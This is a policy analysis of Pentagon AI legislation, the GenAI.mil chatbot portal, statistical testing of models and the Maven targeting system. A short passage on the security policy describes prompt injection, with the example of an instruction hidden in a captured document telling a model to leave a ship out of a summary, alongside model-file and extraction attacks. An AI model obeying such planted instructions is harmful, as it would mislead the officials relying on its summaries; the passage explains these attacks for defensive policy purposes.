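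There is a reasonable case for a threshold. Testers are scarce, and a rule that covered every small tool could leave them too little time to test any system properly. Officials can count users fairly objectively, whereas program managers could argue over whether a tool is "consequential". A widely used system also repeats its mistakes more often. If each of the chatbot's 300,000 users asks two questions a day and 0.1% of the answers contain an important error, the chatbot makes 600 such errors a day. The aid would make 12 errors a day if its 60 users each received 20 suggestions daily and 1% were wrong.

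The chatbot therefore makes 50 times as many errors, but the aid is more dangerous if its average error does more than 50 times as much harm. That seems very likely, since most chatbot errors waste time, while a targeting error can lead to an attack on a house full of civilians. A count of users does not measure the harm from each error. The serious-harm condition does not correct this, because a system that meets it must still have 500 users.

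A better rule would cover any system that has 500 users or that informs decisions to use force, detain people or warn of attack. The Pentagon could adopt such a rule without waiting for Congress. The team's framework has to cover all the models the department uses, and its risk levels could require a full assessment of the targeting aid. Other rules also apply to small systems, including the testing requirement in Trump's June memorandum and, for some weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Under section 1061 of the act, waivers of that directive must be reported to Congress. None of these rules sets a deadline for the Pentagon to assess the targeting aid under the new framework.

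### Security rules for the Pentagon and its contractors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the secretary to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy must address several attacks specific to machine learning. In a model serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when an engineer loads the file. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an instruction in a captured document to leave a ship out of the summary. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy.

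The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but only to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Like an authorization to operate, it therefore does not have to cover ordinary wrong answers.

Congress also asked for a review of the Pentagon's AI security, with a report to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection and assess the risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". Unauthorized software is a risk even if the official platform is secure, because staff who find the approved tool slow may paste documents into a public chatbot.

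Section 1513 extends security duties to contractors. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must work with industry and universities on a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, adds that the framework covers hardware and supply chains as well as software.

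The framework would bind companies only once it was written into their contracts. The Pentagon must therefore amend its purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", so that the requirements apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. This covers both the model's supplier and the company that runs the cloud hosting it. A contract clause on insider threats could, for example, require a cloud operator to show who maintains its machines, which Microsoft's security plan did not make clear.

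The secretary has to weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Suppose the Pentagon required two engineers to approve every change to a model's weights. If this delayed each monthly update by two days, users would spend 24 days a year with a slightly older model. In return, one dishonest or careless engineer could no longer alter the model alone. If forty tenants shared the platform, this would protect all of them, so the rule would probably be worth the delay. Requiring every engineer at the supplier to obtain a security clearance might take a year and keep good models off the platform altogether. That requirement would be harder to justify for engineers who never touch the government's copy.

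Defense Secretary Hegseth seems likely to give more weight to the risks of delay than to security risks. Basumallik and colleagues quote his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They suggest that Congress may have to press the department to take the security risks seriously. Section 1513 gave Congress an early opportunity to do so by requiring the Pentagon to update the defense committees by June 16.

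### Isolated test environments and the committee on advanced AI

Section 1534 creates a task force, also under the chief digital and AI officer, to promote AI "sandboxes", which are secure, isolated computing environments where staff can try out models without affecting operational systems. Congress wants them to serve beginners as well as experts. For example, before relying on a model for a real order, a supply clerk could learn in a sandbox that it sometimes invents part numbers.

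Basumallik and colleagues approve of this emphasis on training but note that Congress said little about how a successful experiment should move into real use. A tool that leaves the sandbox needs to be tested again on the platform that will run it, because the chips and traffic there may differ.

Section 1535 concerns more distant risks. It establishes an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. By January 31, 2027, it must send Congress a report that forecasts how the technology will develop, examines what rivals are doing, and proposes a policy for evaluating and governing advanced systems. The report must also recommend safeguards that keep appropriate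 decisions under human control.

Committees of senior officials have helped the Pentagon act on software and autonomous systems before, according to Basumallik and colleagues. But this committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it has to meet only once every three months. It might meet three or four times before the report is due, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates with less authority. The committee continues until December 31, 2027, so it could spend most of that year putting its recommendations into practice. However, Congress set it no further tasks with deadlines.

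### Whether the Pentagon met the 2026 deadlines

Seven deadlines in these five sections fell between April and August 2026. The public record does not show that the Pentagon met any of them.

| Deadline | Duty | Section | Known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee on advanced AI | 1535 | No public sign by June 30 |
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the sandbox task force | 1534 | Unconfirmed |
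| June 1, 2026 | Set up the cross-functional team | 1533 | Unconfirmed |
| June 16, 2026 | Issue the AI security policy | 1512 | Unconfirmed |
| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on security rules for contractors | 1513 | Unconfirmed |
| August 1, 2026 | Brief Congress on the sandbox task force | 1534 | Unconfirmed |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security | 1512 | Unconfirmed |
| January 1, 2027 | Designate functional leads | 1533 | Not yet due |
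| January 31, 2027 | Report to Congress on advanced AI | 1535 | Not yet due |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | Not yet due |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 | Not yet due |

The entry on the steering committee comes from Basumallik and colleagues. They caution that the Pentagon's silence does not prove failure, because the department did not have to announce the committee or its meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee.

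Section 1533 has a stronger reporting rule, which requires the secretary to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the section's four steps. But a secretary who never sets up the team never owes Congress a briefing about it. Requiring a briefing on the deadline, whether or not the work was finished, would expose delays sooner. The briefings go to Congress and not to the public, so outsiders may learn little even if the Pentagon keeps to the schedule.

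### How far the 2027 bill has gone

The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version of the 2027 act on June 16, 2026. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill to protest the war against Iran (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

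Negotiators then tried to combine the two. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called "negotiated language", but the House introduced a different text within hours. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called the move "unprecedented". Politico said it was unclear what had caused the split or how the chambers would resolve it, so its report does not establish that AI was the reason.

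Neither text was law on December 9. Both chambers would have to pass identical wording and send it to the president. If they do not do so before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the next Congress will have to start over with a new bill. The duties in the 2026 act continue either way.

Congress may have since dropped provisions that were in the summer versions. For example, Cole (2026) reports in *Competing defense bills emerge* that Republicans in both chambers had voted to rename the Pentagon the Department of War, but neither December text includes the change. The table therefore gives the latest confirmed stage of each proposal that bears on assurance.

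| Subject | Proposal | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Pentagon program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities | House subcommittee draft |
| Testing | List of national test sites, with regional hubs | House text of December 8, section 217 |
| Testing | Changes to an alternative test route for some programs | House text of December 8, section 218 |
| Data security | Pilot of automated tools that protect AI systems' data | House text of December 8, section 234 |
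| Computing | Study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs | House text of December 8, section 243 |
| Procurement | Reporting duties for large AI contractors | Separate Senate bill, October |
| Human responsibility | Human authority over lethal force | Senate committee version, June |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027 | House text of December 8, Division F |

The incident program would matter most for shared government compute. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes it as the first department-wide program for reporting, tracking, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If one of forty tenants notices a fault in a shared model, the other 39 may each have to discover it for themselves unless there is a common reporting system. Through such a system, the Pentagon could warn them the same day and ask the operator what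 had changed. The public text of Trump's June memorandum does not assign this job to anyone.

The test sites could help smaller programs. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 CITI PRINT FINAL*, describes a central list of government, university and private facilities that the armed forces could use to test weapons and new technologies. The draft does not limit the list to AI.

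The pilot in section 234 deals with a more immediate problem, sensitive files that the wrong people can open. The section's title in the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) refers to "automated data security posture management", which is software that searches an organization's storage for sensitive files, checks who can open them and flags the ones that are exposed. It could find a secret report in the wrong library before a model summarized it for unauthorized readers. The section probably grew out of an amendment, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, that called for a three-year pilot in the Army.

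On procurement, Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that the draft bills contained AI provisions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a later, separate Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. These measures could give the Pentagon information about commercial frontier models it already uses, which section 1533 leaves to the new assessment framework.

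Senator Mark Kelly added the provision on lethal force in June. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), it is meant to ensure that humans keep authority over decisions to use such force. If the provision became law, a later defence secretary could not remove the requirement by rewriting a directive. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards for military AI in the final act.

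The House has attached the annual intelligence authorization to its defence bill as Division F. Any AI rules in that division would depend on the same unresolved negotiations as the rest of the bill, even if the two chambers agreed on intelligence.

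## GenAI.mil: general-purpose models for the whole military

GenAI.mil is the largest system the new assessment framework is likely to cover. It is a web portal that gives the Pentagon's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. The portal handles sensitive information and has far more than 500 users, so it should count as a major system under the 2026 act. The Pentagon opened it on December 9, 2025, but has until January 2028 to finish the assessment Congress requires. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release.

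### What the portal offers

At first the portal had only Google's Gemini for Government, which can converse and search documents and the web. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) states that every tool on the portal is certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5. A planner may therefore upload a restricted, unclassified supply plan but no Secret material.

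Gemini for Government runs on Google's own commercial cloud, according to Google Cloud (2025), so Google both supplies the model and operates the machines it runs on. Google therefore holds most of the evidence about both. If another company ran the cloud, an agency could compare that company's account with Google's.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both also cleared for Impact Level 5, on August 31, 2026. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them until the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Lopez points out in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get a second and third opinion. This helps most when the models disagree, because the user then knows to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the companies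 probably train on much of the same public text and their models can repeat the same mistake.

About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. Two months after GenAI.mil launched, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it had reached 1.1 million users. In September 2026, Mazol put the number of users at 1.7 million and said about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

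A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The two figures can't both count individual people, because the number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal. Perhaps the higher figure counts someone who uses both Gemini and ChatGPT as two users. By either count, use has grown greatly in a year.

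### What came before, and what users say

The military had several chatbots before GenAI.mil, including NIPRGPT, the Army's CamoGPT and the commercial product AskSage. Mazol described the earlier models as "homebrew" and "bespoke", and said that the Air Force Research Laboratory had developed some of them. A Pentagon task force issued early guidance on generative AI in 2023, but each service took its own approach. By February 2026, all but one of the services had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, and the last has since done the same.

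Many users were unprepared for the change. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* collected reactions a little over a week after the launch. In one Army office, a pop-up announcing "I want YOU to use AI" had made staff wonder if their computers had been hacked. The Pentagon promised free training, but users said they had received no comprehensive guide or formal instruction beyond a ban on uploading personal data.

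Opinions of the tool varied. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and found it covered points he had not considered. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans, although they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. A defence official said people were "furious" because the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Pentagon was shutting down.

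Earlier military chatbots retrieved passages from collections that a unit had chosen itself. Gemini also drew on web content unless the user turned this off, which the same official called "catastrophic for accuracy". The Pentagon claims the opposite, that grounding answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (invented answers), but it published no figures with the claim.

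Both could be right about different tasks. A web search would probably help someone asking for the population of Manila, but it could harm someone asking how to store a particular explosive if it finds an old public manual and the unit has a newer restricted one. The official's more practical complaint was that inexperienced users would not know the setting existed.

### Limits on agents and programming access

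Since March 10, 2026, users have been able to build agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, introduced the tool, Agent Designer, as a way to build them in ordinary language with little or no programming. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised the tool to all three million personnel and suggested uses such as writing after-action reports.

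By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. That averages about eleven runs per agent, but a popular agent may account for thousands, so many of the others have probably had very few. A central office could not test every agent individually, but it could find the few hundred that people use most and test those first.

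In September 2026, however, an official with access to the portal said "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official also complained that GenAI.mil did not work inside email and had no application programming interface (API), which would let other software send requests to a model automatically. The official paid privately for Claude and estimated that 20 minutes' work on a home computer would take four hours on government systems.

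The complaint about agents is wrong if taken literally, because Agent Designer had been available for six months, but the official may have meant agents that write and run code or work across several programs. Earlier in the year, a DefenseScoop review of the platform also included a request for an API that connected reliably to developers' tools. It is unconfirmed whether the limits on email and programming access still applied in December 2026.

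An API would also make testing much easier, because a unit could send a model thousands of test questions overnight and repeat them after every update. Without an API, someone has to paste each question into the chat window, unless the supplier or the portal's managers run the test.

### The January 2026 strategy

A memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026 sets out the strategy behind the portal. Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven "pace-setting projects" and set the goal of giving all personnel leading models at every classification level. He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to do this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases.

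Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with authorizations to operate, contracting rules and hiring rules. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the Pentagon now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks".

The board could waive the Pentagon's own testing rules, but not the assessments that Congress ordered in the 2026 act or, presumably, a president's order. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its decisions, so a tenant may not know which checks the board has waived for a model the tenant uses.

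Hegseth justified this by saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, but Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk. The comparison must also depend on the task, because a poorly aligned model wastes an hour if it is drafting a holiday rota but could strand people if it is planning an evacuation.

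Under the strategy, Hegseth ordered monthly progress reports that focus on how fast the projects deploy their systems, and he wanted future funding to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". The only benchmark he ordered for the content of answers was for "model objectivity", chiefly to detect ideological bias. Managers therefore have a strong incentive to attract users but less reason to count wrong answers, unless the CDAO includes errors in its measure of mission impact.

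### The case for speed and the shortage of testers

Delaying a more accurate model also exposes users to more errors. Suppose the current model makes an important mistake in 4% of summaries and its successor does so in 2%. If the Pentagon spends six months testing the successor, users get twice as many bad summaries during that time as they would with the new model. Slow approval can also drive staff to public chatbots. Some military personnel used these for paperwork before GenAI.mil opened, and one official worried about data leaking to the companies.

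Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could cut the time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). Staff would have to spend some of the saved time checking the draft. Michael argues more broadly, in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the military has to keep pace with American industry.

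Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept part of this case, calling the removal of barriers long overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. A single test of an older military AI system could serve for years because the system did one task and stayed fixed, whereas a general-purpose model does many tasks and changes every few months.

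Two Pentagon offices could do the evaluating, but both have lost staff. The CDAO's Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost people to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent tester, had a larger loss. Kane and Chaudhry write that Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

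Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required, and that the department relies heavily on suppliers' benchmarks. They wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet set up the evaluation team or the testing sandbox that Congress had ordered.

Their warning that staff will bypass tools they do not trust does not fit GenAI.mil well, since half a million people appear to use generative AI almost daily without published accuracy results. People seem willing to try an unproven tool for routine paperwork, but the warning is more plausible for decisions that could get someone killed.

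Their proposed remedy would keep most of the speed. Security officials would normally grant provisional approval to models that change often, while an independent evaluation that nobody could waive would establish whether each model does what its supplier claims. They want Hegseth to make testing capacity a pace-setting project with its own budget, and Congress to fund test centers at universities and federally funded research centers. This seems better than the current arrangement, because automated monitoring can partly make up for looser security approval but can't replace the evaluation.

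### What testing the Pentagon requires and has done

When GenAI.mil opened, Biden's framework did not require performance tests for most everyday drafting. Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires them but sets no pass mark. The Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted software would also apply when staff use the portal to write code.

The CDAO has also published guidelines for testing AI models. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* describes them as detailed but lacking a maintained collection of benchmarks based on military work. A program office that wants to test how well Gemini writes a supply order would have to devise its own questions, and another office might devise different ones.

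General benchmarks are a poor substitute. The CSIS researchers, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, searched a large collection of research papers and found that only about 2% of benchmarking studies of language models concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. Ordinary benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, whereas a staff officer may have three conflicting reports and an ambiguous order.

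Jensen and Atalan suggest testing a model as one would test a junior staff officer, by how well it interprets a commander's intent. They also want "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. For example, one group of staff could write reports to Congress with GenAI.mil and another without it, and reviewers who did not know which reports were written with it could count the errors. This would show whether Michael's 195 saved hours came with a loss of accuracy.

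The known checks on GenAI.mil mainly concern security. The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil "after months of security testing", according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Pentagon's launch release and its account of the August additions describe certifications and features but give no accuracy results for any of the three products. Officials may have run performance tests without publishing the results.

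The ChatGPT case also suggests that the 30-day target is unrealistic for a new supplier. In December 2025 the portal's menu indicated that ChatGPT was coming, but it took more than eight months to arrive. A new version of a product already on the portal could presumably be added much faster, because it can use the existing security authorization. Such updates are also the most likely to be added without a new performance test.

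### Why one test cannot cover every use

In December 2025, users asked DefenseScoop whether they should let the portal write risk assessments for a rifle range or weather analyses for drone flights. A model that writes excellent award citations could still confuse knots with miles per hour in a weather analysis. Testers therefore have to choose a task, decide what counts as a failure, and collect questions that resemble real requests for that task.

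Suppose testers give a model 300 representative questions about range safety and it answers all of them correctly. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If a model fails at a rate *p* and its answers are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 questions, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%.

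A perfect score on 300 questions cannot show that a model's failure rate is 0.1% or lower. A model with that failure rate would get a perfect score about 74% of the time, but many worse models would also get one fairly often. Ruling them out with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 correct answers without a failure, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would achieve that only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). In general, the number of trials without a failure has to be about three divided by the failure rate the testers want to show.

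Demanding a perfect score rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what a 1% standard allows, would answer 300 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can reject fewer good models by asking more questions and allowing a few failures. They have to set the number of allowed failures beforehand, or they could keep adding questions until the result looked acceptable.

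| Failures allowed | Trials to show a rate below 5% | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 60 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 95 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 125 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Mixing many tasks into one test does not save much work. If 300 questions cover 20 tasks equally, each task gets 15. A perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 18% on any one task. The test would measure the average failure rate across the 20 tasks, but a drone pilot needs to know the failure rate on weather analyses.

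The pilot also needs test results for the current model. Whether there are 300 or 3,000 of them, correct answers from one version don't reliably show how the next will perform, because a supplier that improves a model's coding may accidentally make its summaries worse. Earlier results are also unreliable if someone turns off web search, or if a fault in the serving software spoils some answers, as happened to Claude in 2025.

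Mazol said that the Pentagon would bring frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, its most tightly restricted projects. Each copy will need its own tests. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, warned that the department does not have enough computing capacity and wants to match models more closely to their tasks. Moving routine work to smaller models would require fewer chips, but test results for the larger models would no longer apply to that work.

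The work is large but feasible. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to mark an answer, and the Pentagon wants to test a new model on 20 common tasks to the 1% standard. Experts would have to mark 6,000 answers, which would take 1,000 hours. Six people could finish within the 30 days that Hegseth allows. The 0.1% standard would require about 60 people in that time. The department has three million personnel, and half of them use the tool, so it can spare six people to mark answers for an update. It could reserve the stricter standard for the few tasks where an error might injure someone, and allow more than 30 days for those.

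The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for making this kind of standardized, repeated testing a regular part of the Pentagon's process. A shared platform is well suited to this because one central team could test each new version on the common tasks and share the results with every unit. Units with unusual tasks would add their own questions.

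### Fabricated answers and misplaced trust

Language models sometimes invent facts and present them as confidently as true ones. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models fabricated answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Some invented an answer up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested are older than the ones the Pentagon added in August 2026, and the benchmark makes models answer from memory, whereas Gemini on GenAI.mil can search the web and the user's documents. But the results vary so widely that one overall hallucination rate is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform on a particular task. Testers could also use the same method on the portal, by asking about an Army regulation that has never existed and counting how often the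 model describes its contents.

The damage from a fabricated answer depends on whether the user notices the fabrication. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything, according to Joint Base San Antonio. But people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this tendency, called automation bias, as a risk created by the same systems that reduce mental workload.

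The military has seen the consequences of trusting automation too much before. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. As Kane and Chaudhry recount, the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode that had conditioned their crews to trust the system. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the crews had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. Someone drafting a memo with Gemini has much more time to check the output than a missile crew does, but may feel less need to check it.

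A more accurate model can lead to more errors in the drafts that staff send out. Suppose a model makes an important error in 5% of its drafts, and staff who know its weaknesses catch four out of five of those errors. One draft in 100 then goes out with an error. A new version makes errors in only 2% of drafts, but staff see mistakes so rarely that they catch just one in four. Now 1.5 drafts in 100 go out with an error. A test of the model alone would show the improvement in its drafts but miss the increase in errors that get past staff.

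Pressure to use the tool could add to this. Hegseth told the whole department that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". One official refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. People learn to use the tool under such a rule, but it would be safer if the author also had to be able to point to a source for every factual claim.

Users also wanted to know who would be to blame if the portal put a mistake into a document, nobody caught it, and someone died. Trump's June memorandum makes commanders responsible for lawful use, but an inaccurate risk assessment may not break any law. By default, whoever signs the document should answer for it, as they would if a junior colleague had drafted it. That is fair only if they have had the time and training to check it.

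A year after the launch, the Pentagon was still creating "very basic" but required AI training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026). The course would be a good opportunity to measure over-reliance on AI. Each trainee could review ten AI-written drafts, three of which contain a planted error, without being told how many to expect. The Pentagon could then combine the share of planted errors that trainees miss with the model's error rate on the same task to estimate how many mistakes reach finished documents.

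## Maven: AI in target selection

Maven is the Pentagon's program for using AI to find military targets and speed up attacks on them. A mistake in Maven can lead to a strike on the wrong building, whereas a mistake on GenAI.mil usually ends up in a document, where somebody may still correct it. The US military relied on Maven in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. On the first day, American missiles killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab. In an account published in September, officials named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, but the Pentagon had not yet released its review.

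The program's main product, a software platform called Maven Smart System, had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Its main contractor, Palantir, claims that the number of users doubles every six months, so CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has grown to about 80,000. With that many users, the platform almost certainly counts as a major system under the 2026 defence act. The Pentagon has to assess it by January 2028, almost two years after the war began.

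### Image models, platform and language models

People use the name "Maven" for image models, for Palantir's platform and for the language models that Palantir added later.

The image models are the oldest part of Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Maven's models search the images for vehicles, people and buildings and label what they find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over this work in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the detections also go to several other platforms. A bad update to one model could therefore mislead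 people who have never used Maven Smart System.

Palantir's platform combines these detections with other intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024. MeriTalk (2025) puts the contract's maximum value at $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced that the platform would become a permanent program and moved its oversight to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The CDAO's chief also leads the team that Congress ordered to write the framework for assessing AI models, so the office will help judge a product it manages.

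The language models run through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, search documents they have uploaded, and look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. One unnamed NGA official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that by the official's estimate language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain in speed from the image models.

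An image model can misclassify a truck as a missile launcher, the platform can attach an old record to a new picture, and a language model can output a false link between two reports. Testing only the image models would miss the other two faults.

### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a warehouse. An image model marks the launcher with a yellow box on an analyst's screen. The platform shows the same spot on a map, with radar data, intercepted signals and earlier reports about the site. The analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

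The military needs more than a correct label to decide whether it may attack. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the Army exercises that shaped the platform, in which soldiers found and identified a possible target, then practised locating it, checking that it was lawful, ranking it against others and assigning it to a unit that could fire. Checking that a target is lawful requires finding out who uses the site and whether families live next door, which a picture of a launcher cannot show.

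The software also helps the user choose a weapon by proposing and ranking aircraft or other forces. The user can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a person selects the target and orders the strike, but these cannot show how carefully people do this during a war.

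The platform clearly saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but the comparison does not establish this because CSIS gives no error rates for either group.

A smaller staff does not necessarily give each target less thought. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. But a staff of 20 is less likely than one of 2,000 to include somebody who knows that a building has changed hands.

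### Published accuracy and the accreditation scheme

Public accuracy figures for Maven are scarce, and the clearest come from its first weeks in use. In December 2017, an early model analysed video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. A few days into the trials, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and a handful of software updates, it reached about 80%, according to a Defense One report that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reproduces.

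These figures describe one kind of drone in one region, and the model is now nine years old. They also combine very different kinds of mistakes. If a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 objects, it matters a great deal whether it has confused two types of house or mistaken farm trucks for military ones. NGA now says Maven's accuracy meets or exceeds human performance, but gives no figures or test conditions.

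NGA has a scheme for judging image models, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models. (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from maps and images.) The agency launched the scheme as a pilot in September 2024 to evaluate how soundly a program develops and tests its models (NGA, 2024). Each model gets a standard "model card", which normally summarizes a model's purpose, training, test results and known limits. MeriTalk reports that NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, one of them from Maven. In 2026 NGA began inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

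The scheme is valuable because it examines performance, which an authorization to operate does not. However, a model from a developer with sound methods could still do badly over snow-covered forest if it was tested mainly on desert images. The scheme also covers only image models, not the platform's records, the language models or the people who use them. It is not public whether the models used over Iran were accredited, or whether Maven Smart System accepts unaccredited models.

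### The campaign against Iran

The best-known figure from the war is about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but accounts differ on whether these were targets generated or targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through the platform to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS writes that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000, ten times as many as it could have managed before.

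If both accounts are right, the military either struck nearly everything the system proposed or took some targets from elsewhere. The share of proposals that reviewers rejected is not public. That figure would be useful evidence, because reviewers who reject almost nothing may not be checking much.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

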